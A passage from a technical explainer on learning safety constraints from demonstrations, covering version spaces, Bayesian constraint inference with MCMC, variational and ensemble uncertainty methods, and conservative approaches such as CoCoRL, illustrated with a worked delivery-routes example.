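When the constraints are boxes, one set of multipliers is enough for every $\theta$ in the box, although in principle each $\theta$ could need its own. If an edge can move while the demonstration stays the same, the demonstration cannot touch it at every $\theta$ in the box, so complementary slackness sets its multiplier to zero. The problem also needs yes-or-no variables, because a state is outside a box if it lies beyond any one of the sides. Chou and colleagues maximise the geometric mean of the half-widths instead of the volume, because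 it is largest for the same box and easier to compute. The result is a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which commercial solvers can handle.

The paper proves two theorems about the algorithm. One is that if the algorithm stops, the recorded boxes cover the entire version space, whatever form the constraint takes, because the algorithm continues as long as any consistent $\theta$ lies outside them.

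The other theorem is that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds if the forbidden region is a union of boxes. In that case the version space is a finite union of boxes, because each condition compares one edge with one recorded value. Extending the sides of these boxes divides the parameter space into finitely many cells. The largest consistent box always consists of whole cells, because otherwise it could grow, so each round removes at least one cell. In the restricted-zone example, the lines $a=4$ and $b=6$ make four cells. Three are consistent, and the algorithm removes two in the first round and the other in the second.

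When boundaries are slanted or curved, the version space may have slanted or curved sides too, and covering it exactly could take infinitely many boxes. In these cases, Chou and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments together, such as parallelograms. Zonotopes fit these regions better, but the optimisation is harder, the volume is only approximate, and the proof that the algorithm stops no longer applies.

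### What demonstrations cannot settle

Finding the entire version space does not resolve the ambiguity in the demonstrations. Some of that ambiguity comes from the choice of tasks. Every allowed state lies on the optimal solution to some task, so well-chosen demonstrations could eventually prove every allowed state safe. But demonstrations cannot always prove that a forbidden state is forbidden. Chou and colleagues give the example of a forbidden region with a long straight edge, where the demonstrators minimise path length. No path shorter than a demonstration enters the region at just one point along that edge, so the learner cannot prove any particular point there forbidden without further assumptions about the region's shape.

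The system's dynamics also limit what can be inferred from demonstrations. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, the demonstrator has no alternatives to reject, so the trajectory gives no evidence of constraints. Without an assumed shape for the forbidden region, finer time steps also narrow the band of states along its edge that can be proved forbidden, and in continuous time only the edge itself can be.

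Uncertainty about what the demonstrators want can be more damaging. Chou and colleagues tried two sets of possible cost functions on the same demonstrations. The first had only two unknown weights, but these could be negative, so it included demonstrators who prefer long paths. Such demonstrators would make the recorded detours even without an obstacle, so the learner could not prove any state safe or unsafe. The second had 20 unknown weights, all positive, so every possible demonstrator disliked long paths, and the learner recovered the obstacle exactly. The number of unknowns therefore matters less than whether any possible motive would explain the behaviour without a constraint.

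### When a demonstration is faulty

The main weakness of the version space is that it eliminates candidates permanently. Suppose X is legal but one courier takes Y out of habit. A learner that assumes exact optimality deletes every candidate that permits X, including the true one, and marks X as guaranteed-unsafe. If another courier later uses X, no candidate is left, so the designer at least learns that an assumption is wrong. If all the couriers share the habit, the error goes undetected.

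One way researchers soften this is to treat a lower-cost trajectory as forbidden only if its cost is lower by a clear margin. Chou and colleagues did this with demonstrations from people steering a simulated car. If a demonstration cost $c$, they treated trajectories costing less than $0.9c$ as certainly forbidden, and reduced the probability steadily from 1 at $0.9c$ to 0 at $c$. The learned constraint still had larger errors than in any of the paper's other experiments. This margin would not help with the habitual courier either. X costs 4, which is less than nine tenths of Y's cost (5.4), so X would still be treated as forbidden. A wider margin would help, but it would also discard more valid evidence.

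In their 2019 method, Chou and colleagues let the solver disregard some of the lower-cost trajectories, but as few as possible. With the KKT conditions, they penalise departures from stationarity and complementary slackness instead of forbidding them. In the parking example, suppose the true limit is 8 and the customer is at 10. A careless courier stops at 7 and a careful one at 8. The exact conditions require both $\theta=7$ and $\theta=8$, so no value satisfies them. The penalised version returns the correct value of 8 and attributes the whole discrepancy to the careless courier. With only the careless courier's record, it would still return 7.

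Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over to the version with penalties, because nobody knows in general how far a demonstration of a given inefficiency departs from the KKT conditions. They still got good results, inferring the bartender's constraints from five imperfect demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality. Later researchers have also had to allow for errors. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) applies the KKT conditions to video, where errors in tracking objects and in the learned model of their motion can leave the exact problem without a solution. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) addresses noisy demonstrations in the related problem of inferring the demonstrator's cost function. Outside robotics, Hirsh's *Generalizing Version Spaces* (1994) had already extended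 Mitchell's approach to inconsistent data.

The tolerances in Chou and colleagues' work and in the keypoint method allow for demonstrators who are inefficient, but not for those who break the rules. Primal feasibility remains strict, so every visited state counts as allowed. In the 2018 method, when a new demonstration enters a cell that the learner had marked as guaranteed-unsafe, the learner drops that inference and treats the cell as safe. This is reasonable only if people are more often inefficient than disobedient.

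### Computing cost

Finding every constraint that fits the demonstrations is much harder than finding one. In the worst case on a grid, it means checking every possible set of forbidden cells. Testing each cell separately avoids that, but each test requires solving an integer program, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. The 2019 method by Chou and colleagues needs more of these variables for each added trajectory, so more evidence makes the problem slower to solve.

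For the bartender, Chou and colleagues needed 17 seconds on a laptop to find one constraint that fitted all the demonstrations, and then about 16 seconds to classify each state. At that rate, checking a thousand states would take a planner about four and a half hours. Extracting the version space once can avoid these repeated tests, but the time this takes varies widely. They report one second for a problem with 30 parameters, 20 minutes for a robot arm next to a shelf, and 30 minutes for a curved boundary with only four parameters.

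Ambiguous evidence takes especially long to process. When the robot's sensors labelled 30,000 individual points as free or blocked, Chou and colleagues could update the version space in 1.4 seconds. When the arm bumped into something and the contact showed only that at least one of 300 points was blocked, the update took 30 minutes, because the solver had to check which points those might be. They suggest dividing the parameter space into separate regions and searching them in parallel.

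## Computing a posterior over constraints

A posterior gives each candidate constraint a probability, so a careless trip makes some candidates less likely without ruling them out. In a version space, every candidate counts equally, and one odd demonstration can remove a candidate for good. On the delivery routes, all four candidates keep some probability if the couriers are only noisily optimal.

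Written out in full, Bayes' rule is

$$P(C\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'}P(D\mid C')\,P(C')}.$$

The numerator is a product computed for one candidate, and the denominator sums that product over every candidate in the hypothesis class. The sum is easy with four candidates but infeasible for an eight-by-eight grid, which has about 18 billion billion candidates. The methods in use differ mainly in how they avoid this sum.

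### The posterior on the delivery routes

Suppose the couriers are noisily optimal with $\beta=0.5$, which makes them less careful than in the earlier example with $\beta=1$. Each route has a weight of $e^{-0.5\times\text{cost}}$, which is 0.135 for X, 0.050 for Y and 0.007 for Z. The probability that a courier takes Y is Y's weight divided by the total weight of the open routes. This is 0.259 if nothing is forbidden and 1 if X and Z are both forbidden. The likelihood for three trips is the cube of the likelihood for one. With a uniform prior, the results are as follows.

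| Forbidden | Likelihood of one trip along Y | Posterior after one trip | Posterior after three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.259 | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| X | 0.881 | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| Z | 0.269 | 11.2% | 1.1% |
| X and Z | 1 | 41.5% | 58.1% |

Adding the two rows in which X is forbidden gives a probability of 0.78 after one trip and 0.98 after three. For Z, the probabilities are 0.53 and 0.59. Z's probability rises only because couriers this careless would occasionally take Z if it were open.

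The most probable candidate after one trip forbids both routes, but its probability is only 41.5 per cent. A learner that returned only this candidate would report both X and Z as forbidden, without indicating that the evidence against X is far stronger.

### Why a plan needs the joint distribution

The table is a joint distribution because it assigns a probability to every complete set of prohibitions. The probabilities of 0.78 for X and 0.53 for Z are marginals, which describe each route separately. We can always compute the marginals from the joint distribution, but not always the other way round.

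The difference matters because a plan usually passes through many states and is acceptable only if all of them are allowed. Suppose a route uses ten streets, each allowed with probability 95 per cent. If the streets are independent, the probability that the whole route is allowed is 60 per cent. If a single rule opens or closes all ten together, the probability is 95 per cent. If at most one of them can be closed, it is 50 per cent. The marginals are identical in all three cases, so a planner that has only the marginals must guess, and may refuse a good route or accept a bad one.

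Demonstrations often create this kind of dependence between constraints. Suppose route X consists of two streets, A and B, and exactly optimal couriers avoid it, so at least one of the streets must be closed. With a uniform prior, three candidates remain equally likely (A closed, B closed, both closed), so each street is open with probability one third. Multiplying the marginals gives a one-in-nine chance that both are open, even though the evidence rules that out.

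Putting the probability on the parameters of the constraint can keep the dependence between states. Chou and colleagues did this in their 2020 work on uncertainty-aware planning, building a belief over the parameters from the version space. Each parameter value fixes the status of every state, so the belief gives a joint distribution over those statuses.

### Sampling sets of prohibitions

The best-known way to compute a posterior over constraints adapts Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring rewards. The version in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models the demonstrator as usually picking actions with a high long-term value, and randomly samples likely reward functions from the posterior. Researchers soon applied Bayesian methods to constraints too. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues inferred both goals and constraints from demonstrations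 of robot manipulation in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar presented a general method, known as BICRL, in the 2021 workshop paper *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and Papadimitriou and colleagues published the full version in 2022.

BICRL has one yes-or-no variable for each state, which records whether the state is forbidden, and one number $\lambda$ for the penalty on entering a forbidden state. These have to be interpreted together, since a forbidden state with a penalty near zero has almost no effect on behaviour. The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the likelihood as

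$$P(D\mid C,\lambda)\ \propto\ \prod_t \exp\big(Q_{C,\lambda}(s_t,a_t)-V_{C,\lambda}(s_t)\big),\qquad V_{C,\lambda}(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_{C,\lambda}(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ measures how well the demonstrator can expect to do after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with penalties deducted. $V$ combines the $Q$ values of all actions available in that state. The difference $Q-V$ is never positive, and it is close to zero when the chosen action was much better than the alternatives. Because the likelihood is a product over individual choices, BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from disconnected state-action pairs. For example, it can use a record of which way a courier turned at one junction even if the rest of the trip is missing.

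To avoid summing over all the candidates, BICRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program moves from candidate to candidate at random, under a rule that makes the share of time it spends at each one approach that candidate's posterior probability. One step goes like this:

1. Pick a state at random and flip its label, from allowed to forbidden or back. In some steps, change the penalty by a small random amount instead.
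2. Solve the planning problem under the altered candidate to obtain the new values of $Q$ and $V$.
3. Multiply the new likelihood by the new prior probability, and divide by the same product for the current candidate.
4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the altered candidate. If it is below 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and record the current candidate again.

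The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both candidates, so it cancels in the third step. Suppose the current candidate is {X} on the delivery routes after one trip. If the program proposes adding Z, the ratio is 1/0.881, so it always moves. If it proposes removing X, the ratio is 0.259/0.881, or 0.29, so it moves about three times in ten. After three trips, the ratio for removing X falls to 0.026. In a long run on the one-trip evidence, the program would spend about 37 per cent of its steps at {X}, matching the table.

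The planning in the second step takes most of the computation. The probability of a demonstration depends on what else the demonstrator could have done, and changing a single cell can affect the value of alternatives far away. Closing a bridge, for example, lowers the value of every street that leads to it. With three routes, the program only has to add up three weights, but on a grid it has to recompute the values of all the states by dynamic programming. A chain of 10,000 steps therefore means solving 10,000 planning problems, even though consecutive candidates usually differ in one cell.

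The hierarchical version of BICRL reduces this computation by treating parts of the domain separately. Each quadrant of an eight-by-eight grid has 65,536 candidates, and each planning problem is smaller too. But the division loses information if the detour in a demonstration could be due to a closure in either of two quadrants, because separate inferences cannot represent that at least one of those closures must be real.

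Each recorded sample is a complete set of prohibitions, so BICRL gives a joint distribution over constraints. We can estimate the probability that a plan is acceptable as the fraction of samples that permit every state on it. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. They also propose using the posterior to choose informative questions and compute robust policies. But the evidence comes mainly from small problems with discrete states, and Liu and colleagues describe extending the method to continuous spaces as an open problem.

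### Avoiding the planning problem with ranked groups

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown) removes the planning step by learning from recorded trajectories that a person has sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner only compares these trajectories with one another, so it doesn't need to work out what else the demonstrator could have done.

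Let $\bar R(\tau)$ be the average reward per step of trajectory $\tau$, including penalties. If $\tau_i$ is in a better group than $\tau_j$, the model gives that ranking the probability

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R(\tau_i)-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R(\tau_i)-m}+e^{\beta\bar R(\tau_j)}}.$$

The designer can set the margin $m$ separately for each pair of groups. With a large $m$, a candidate fits well only if it puts a wide gap between the two groups, so the designer can express that one violation is far worse than another. Without the margin, the model treats every ranking alike. Papadimitriou and Brown give the example of a car that should avoid both pedestrians and tree branches, but not with equal priority. Their program samples much as BICRL does, flipping the yes-or-no variable for one feature or adjusting that feature's penalty, but each step requires only sums over stored trajectories.

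In one experiment, a point moved across a plane with two forbidden regions, whose true penalties were 10 and 100. Given 60 trajectories in each of three groups, the program correctly identified both constraints. A similar method without the yes-or-no variables also assigned penalties to harmless features. To estimate the larger penalty better, the researchers assumed a user could tell them that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. They tried various margins and kept those that reproduced this ratio.

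They also tested two simulated running robots, with forbidden zones that began at positions 8 and 10. The new method's mean squared error in the inferred position was 0.07 for one robot and 0.20 for the other. For an earlier method called Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), which alternates between learning a policy and a constraint, the errors were 70 and 103. ICL therefore misplaced the boundaries by about 8 and 10 units, putting them close to where the robots started. The new method took just under an hour per robot, while ICL took around six hours.

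The difference in accuracy is partly due to the data. The preference method received 100 trajectories labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while ICL received 200 that were supposed to be good, some of which broke the rule. Labelled violations are direct evidence of where a boundary lies. They are easy to produce in a simulator, but with real vehicles someone has to actually break the rule. On the delivery routes, a dispatcher who marked a trip along Z as bad would provide strong evidence that Z is forbidden, but the couriers' files contain no such trip.

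The program samples a joint distribution over the features and their penalties but returns only the most probable values. The sampled posterior is also likely to be too narrow for a dataset of 180 trajectories. Three groups of 60 trajectories yield 10,800 comparisons, and the likelihood multiplies them as though each were independent evidence.

### Checking that the sampling has converged

MCMC gives correct probabilities only in the long run, and a chain that has not yet run long enough can look stable. Suppose a demonstrator's detour makes sense only if a wall of five cells blocks a corridor, and the wall could stand in either of two places. Each cell has a 10 per cent prior probability of being forbidden. A chain that flips one cell at a time can get from one wall to the other only by opening a gap in the current wall, which leaves the detour unexplained, or by building the whole of the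 other wall first. Each extra forbidden cell makes a candidate nine times less probable, so the candidate with both walls is 59,049 times less probable than a candidate with only one. The chain may therefore stay with one wall for tens of thousands of steps, giving that wall an estimated probability near one when the correct probability is one half.

The standard precaution is to run several chains from very different starting points, for example with nothing forbidden, with everything forbidden except the visited states, and with random labels. After discarding the early part of each chain, which still depends on where it started, one compares the rest. For a quantity such as the probability that a certain cell is forbidden, let $W$ be the average variance within the chains, $B$ the variance between their means and $n$ the number of samples in each chain. The usual statistic is

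$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{B}{W}}.$$

If the chains agree, $\hat R$ is close to 1, and a common rule is to continue sampling until it falls below 1.01. In the example of the two walls, every chain would have about the same number of forbidden cells, so computing $\hat R$ on that number would not reveal the problem. Computing it on the status of individual cells or on the estimated risk of the agent's intended plan would. If a cell's label never changes in any chain, $W$ is zero and $\hat R$ is undefined, so one has to compare the labels directly.

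Successive samples also resemble one another, so 10,000 of them may contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. That is enough to estimate a probability near one half to within about 5 percentage points, but too few to detect rare dangers reliably. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, there is a 37 per cent chance that the violation will not appear in any of 100 independent samples.

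Two further checks use problems with known answers. On a small problem, such as the four candidates on the delivery routes, the designer can compute the posterior exactly and compare it with the sampler's output. On a larger one, the designer can draw a constraint from the prior, simulate demonstrations under it and run the whole procedure, then repeat this many times. Of the cells that the program gives a 70 per cent probability of being forbidden, about 70 per cent should actually be forbidden. Passing these checks means the computation is sound, but doesn't confirm that real demonstrators behave as the model assumes.

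### Fitting a distribution in continuous spaces

When states and actions are continuous, a program can't flip the label of one state at a time. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer picks a convenient family of distributions and trains a neural network to find the member closest to the posterior.

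For each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, the network outputs a Beta distribution, which is a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The number in question is the feasibility $\phi$, the degree to which the action should be allowed, and the cost is $1-\phi$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid\phi)\big]-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

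The expectation is high when constraints drawn from the fitted distribution $q$ explain the demonstrations well. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each Beta distribution is from the prior $p$, so the sum discourages departures that the data do not support. The sum covers only pairs in the training data, and elsewhere the distribution depends on how the network extrapolates.

This method estimates uncertainty separately for each pair and does not produce a joint distribution. Similar states receive similar Beta distributions because they share a network, but the model cannot represent the fact that street A or street B must be closed.

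Much of the information about uncertainty is also lost before planning. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which computes constraints that hold at a chosen level of confidence, earlier Bayesian methods of this kind return the mean constraint as a point estimate. The benchmark paper instead describes an agent that has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. But when the limit applies to expected total cost, the two procedures are nearly equivalent, because the average of the sampled costs is the cost at the mean. Suppose the distribution for one action is spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the distribution for another is concentrated around 0.5. Their means are equal, so the agent treats the two actions alike, even though the network is far less certain about the first.

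The experiments used five simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. Two more tasks used a simulator built from recordings of German motorway traffic. One set a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and the other required a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars. The table compares the variational method with a single-estimate method based on the work of Anwar and colleagues. The reward is what the agent collected without breaking the rule.

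| Task | Violation rate, single estimate | Violation rate, variational | Reward, single estimate | Reward, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 31% | 24% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Driving, distance | 41% | 31% | 2.2 | 4.6 |

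The variational method had fewer violations on six of the seven tasks and usually earned more reward, although the differences in driving reward are small compared with the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower violation rates to the method's modelling of uncertainty, but the comparison cannot confirm this because the two methods also penalise large constraints differently. Violation rates of 24 to 59 per cent on four of the tasks are also far too high for an important rule.

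The same paper tested the methods on seven-by-seven grids, where the researchers could inspect the learned constraints directly. Most of the methods, including the variational one, produced policies close to the expert's, but in most settings the learned constraints forbade more than the true ones did.

### Gaussian processes, dropout and ensembles

Several techniques measure uncertainty with less computation than sampling from the posterior over constraint sets. If a Gaussian process gives the constraint function mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at a state, the state is allowed with probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Qiu and colleagues use this probability to decide which states are safe enough to start or end a new demonstration. A state with $\mu=-1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ is allowed with probability 98 per cent. A state with $\mu=-2$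 and $\sigma=2$ is allowed with probability only 84 per cent, even though its mean is further inside the permitted region, because its standard deviation is larger.

A Gaussian process also specifies how the values at different states vary together, so it is a joint distribution. Chou and colleagues used this structure in 2021 to plan trajectories that meet a specified probability of safety exactly. The correlations depend heavily on a smoothness assumption, usually that nearby states have similar values. This assumption suits a single obstacle with an uncertain edge, but it does not capture evidence that one of two distant streets must be closed.

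A common technique for neural networks is dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Designers normally use it only during training. *When to ASK* (2026) describes leaving dropout on after training and running the same input through the network many times, which gives a range of predictions as if from several networks. The aim is to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the environment and remains however much data there is.

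Liu and colleagues' survey describes a constraint-learning method by Xu and Liu that relies on this distinction. The method uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. It takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every run gives an action a 50 per cent chance of being allowed, the result is zero, because the runs agree on the odds and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the runs predict that the action is certainly allowed and half that it is certainly forbidden, the result is one bit, the maximum, and all the uncertainty is epistemic. A learner ought to produce this second pattern for route Z.

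The uncertainty estimate from dropout depends partly on settings that have nothing to do with the evidence. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) explains that the dropout rate and the size of the network's weights together determine how much epistemic uncertainty the network reports. The designer therefore has to tune the rate or learn it from data before treating the output as a probability. Dropout gives a joint distribution over constraints only if the same units stay off while the network labels every state, so that each run produces one complete map of the constraints. If the dropped units change from state to state, dropout gives only a separate uncertainty estimate for each state.

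An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and the variance of their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) uses an ensemble to model a robot's unknown dynamics. If the networks modeled constraints instead, each would be one complete candidate, so the ensemble would preserve correlations between states. This approach requires a handful of full training runs rather than planning for thousands of candidates.

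An ensemble's weakness is that its members usually share a training procedure, so they tend to resolve ambiguity the same way. Ten networks trained by the usual alternation between policy and classifier could all permit route Z, giving zero variance even though no courier has ever driven it.

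## Deciding about states no demonstration entered

The couriers' records don't show whether route Z is open, but a robot choosing a route still has to treat it as either open or closed. Researchers have developed two opposite defaults for such cases. One is the minimal constraint set, which forbids only what is needed to explain the couriers' behaviour. If the couriers are optimal, it forbids only X and leaves Z open. The other is the tightest rule, which permits only Y, the one route the couriers prove safe, and so closes Z.

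### Forbidding as little as possible

Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature, and always choose the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour. This choice follows from the noisy-optimality model, in which a prohibition that a demonstration satisfies doesn't change the demonstration's weight, so it can raise the demonstration's probability only by reducing the total weight of the trajectories still allowed.

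Finding the best combination of prohibitions directly is an NP-hard problem known as maximum coverage. The step-by-step version takes much less computation. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ additions, the behaviour it has ruled out has at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ times the probability of the behaviour that the best set of $i$ prohibitions would rule out. This fraction is 75 per cent for two prohibitions and never falls below 63 per cent.

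Each added prohibition on undemonstrated behaviour improves the fit at least slightly, so the procedure stops when the improvement no longer exceeds a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted distributions of trajectories. They rejected the probability of the whole dataset as a measure because it depends on the number of demonstrations, even when each one is equally probable.

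On the delivery routes with $\beta=0.5$, the divergence is 1.35 with nothing forbidden, 0.13 with X forbidden and zero with both X and Z forbidden. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, the procedure would forbid X and then, by a narrow margin, Z. With $\beta=1$, forbidding Z would reduce the divergence by only 0.02, so the procedure would stop at X. Whether the procedure leaves Z open therefore depends on how careful the designer assumes the couriers are.

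Scobee and Sastry also tested the procedure on people. They recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and divided the floor into cells one foot square. The procedure detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden, and it also marked three empty cells.

A minimal set can also put a prohibition in the wrong place. If X consists of streets A and B, at least one of which must be closed, forbidding either would explain the couriers' detour, so a minimal set forbids only one. If it forbids A when only B is closed, the robot will avoid A for no reason and may drive down B on another errand.

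### Permitting only what is proved safe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* uses the opposite default. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), needs safe demonstrations but not their rewards.

CoCoRL judges whole policies by their feature expectations. For a policy $\pi$, these form a vector $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ that lists the expected discounted total of each feature, such as distance driven at night. The method assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, so the expected total cost is $J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf{f}(\pi)$. The weights $\phi_j$ and the limit $\xi_j$ are both unknown. If two demonstrators $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ each respect the limit, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

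$$\lambda J_j(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2)\ \le\ \lambda\xi_j+(1-\lambda)\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

A policy whose feature expectations are a mixture of theirs therefore respects the limit too. This holds for every cost at once, whatever the weights are. CoCoRL permits exactly the policies whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones, which is the set of all their mixtures:

$$\mathcal{S}=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

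Every policy in $\mathcal{S}$ is safe, by the safety theorem. For example, suppose the rules limit only weighted sums of the kilometres driven in the old town and the kilometres driven at night. One courier averages 2 kilometres in the old town and none at night, another averages none in the old town and 4 at night, and a third averages none of either. A plan with 1 kilometre of each matches a mixture of half the first courier, a quarter of the second and a quarter of the third, so it is safe even if it uses a street that no courier has entered. A plan with 1.5 kilometres in the old town and 2 at night would need three quarters of the first courier and half of the second. CoCoRL rejects it because those weights add up to more than 1.

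A corollary shows that no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The hull has flat sides, and each side corresponds to a limit on a weighted sum of features. The true rules could therefore permit exactly the hull, and for suitable rewards every demonstrator would still be optimal under them. Any policy outside the hull would then break a rule. To permit more policies, the designer needs other knowledge, such as the shape of the forbidden regions.

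Whether CoCoRL allows the robot to enter an unvisited state depends on the features. In a finite environment, the designer can use the expected number of visits to each state-action pair as the features. Any cost is then a weighted sum of features, so the method needs no assumption about what the rules depend on. But if no demonstrator visits a state, its expected number of visits is zero in every mixture, so CoCoRL forbids it. The method also prevents the robot from visiting any state more often than the demonstrator who visited it most. On the delivery routes, the hull shrinks to a single point, so the robot must take Y every time.

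Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only repeat what the demonstrators did, and so may perform very badly on new tasks. The CoCoRL experiments partly support this. The researchers compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator that stored all the demonstrators' policies and picked the best one for each new reward. The two performed identically in grid worlds whose dynamics stayed the same, because a reward that is linear in the features is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner corresponds to a demonstrator's policy. The objection is weaker when a few features describe many situations, as in the old town example.

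Each grid world was ten cells by ten, with 20 goals and 10 cells subject to limits. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew, and it stayed safe when the researchers changed the goals. It also stayed safe when it learned the constraints in a grid where the agent moved at random 20 per cent of the time and applied them in one where the agent never did. The stored policies broke the limits in that last test. Among the methods based on inferring rewards, even one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards was unsafe.

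The driving tests used a simulated crossroads, with features for position, speed, heading, crashes and leaving the road. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, but the car had to go straight on. CoCoRL drove safely and, with about 200 demonstrations, also earned high returns. With fewer demonstrations, the set of permitted policies was sometimes so small that the search, which relied on random exploration, found none. The car then stood still before the junction and earned nothing. Any policy the search found in the set was safe, but the theorem does not show that standing still is safe. The researchers knew that it was safe at their crossroads, but it would not be on a motorway.

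Simpler methods of forbidding unfamiliar states do not have CoCoRL's guarantee. Yang and Sibai tested one of these, ROCBF, which treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. With a simple robot that had to pass a round obstacle, ROCBF caused no collisions but reached the goal in only 10 per cent of runs. Their own method, which builds on that of Kim and colleagues, also caused no collisions and reached the goal in 81 per cent. With a car that moved at a fixed speed and could only steer, ROCBF collided in 69 per cent of runs and their method in 2 per cent.

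### The drift towards larger prohibitions

The noisy-optimality likelihood favours larger prohibitions. Suppose two candidate constraints both permit every demonstration, but the stricter one forbids some behaviour that the other allows. If that behaviour has probability $p$ on each trip under the more permissive candidate, each recorded trip is $1/(1-p)$ times as probable under the stricter one. This factor is never below 1, so such records can never favour the more permissive candidate. After $n$ trips, the likelihood ratio in favour of the stricter candidate is $1/(1-p)^n$.

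On the delivery routes with $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform prior, the probability that Z is forbidden is 0.53 after one trip along Y, 0.59 after three and 0.78 after ten. A sparse prior only delays this rise. If X and Z each have a 10 per cent prior probability of being forbidden, the probability that Z is forbidden passes 0.5 on the eighteenth trip.

The rise is justified only if the couriers are that careless, since optimal couriers would never need Z whether or not it was allowed. A designer can check how much depends on this assumption by repeating the calculation with a larger $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the probability after ten trips is 0.55, so most of the increase to 0.78 came from the assumed carelessness.

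In larger problems, the effect adds up over many poor alternatives. Suppose X and Z are closed, but a thousand winding routes are open, each with a travel cost of 16. At $\beta=0.5$, each has a tiny weight, but their combined weight is almost seven times that of Y. According to the model, a courier would take one of them on 87 per cent of trips. A single trip along Y therefore makes a candidate that forbids them all nearly eight times as probable relative to one that allows them, even though no sensible courier would use them.

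Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that train a policy. These methods commonly use entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for acting unpredictably. The trained policy then has some chance of visiting every reachable state, so the constraint that best separates that policy from the expert forbids every state the expert didn't visit. This constraint is likely to work poorly on a new task because it also forbids safe behaviour that the expert had no use for.

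### Learning from several tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks can show whether the unvisited states are allowed. Suppose the couriers also serve a second customer. They could reach this customer along Z at a travel cost of 5 or by the ring road at 9. If they take Z, it is allowed. If they are competent and always take the ring road, Z is probably forbidden. A few deliveries to this customer reveal more about Z than any number of deliveries to the first.

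Kim and colleagues use this idea in their multi-task method. They assume that all tasks share the same environment and constraint, and that they know each task's reward. The method trains a separate policy for each task under the current constraint, updates the constraint to separate the policies' combined behaviour from the combined demonstrations, and repeats. They consider only constraints under which all the experts are safe, so the method can allow a corridor even if only one expert uses it.

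They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a penalty that the learner couldn't observe. The ten tasks each had a different combination of starting point and goal. With demonstrations of all ten, the method matched the experts' performance and safety after one round and approximately recovered the maze after more rounds. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them, by averaging or taking the maximum, also failed. The evaluation used the ten training tasks, so it does not directly measure performance on an unfamiliar one.

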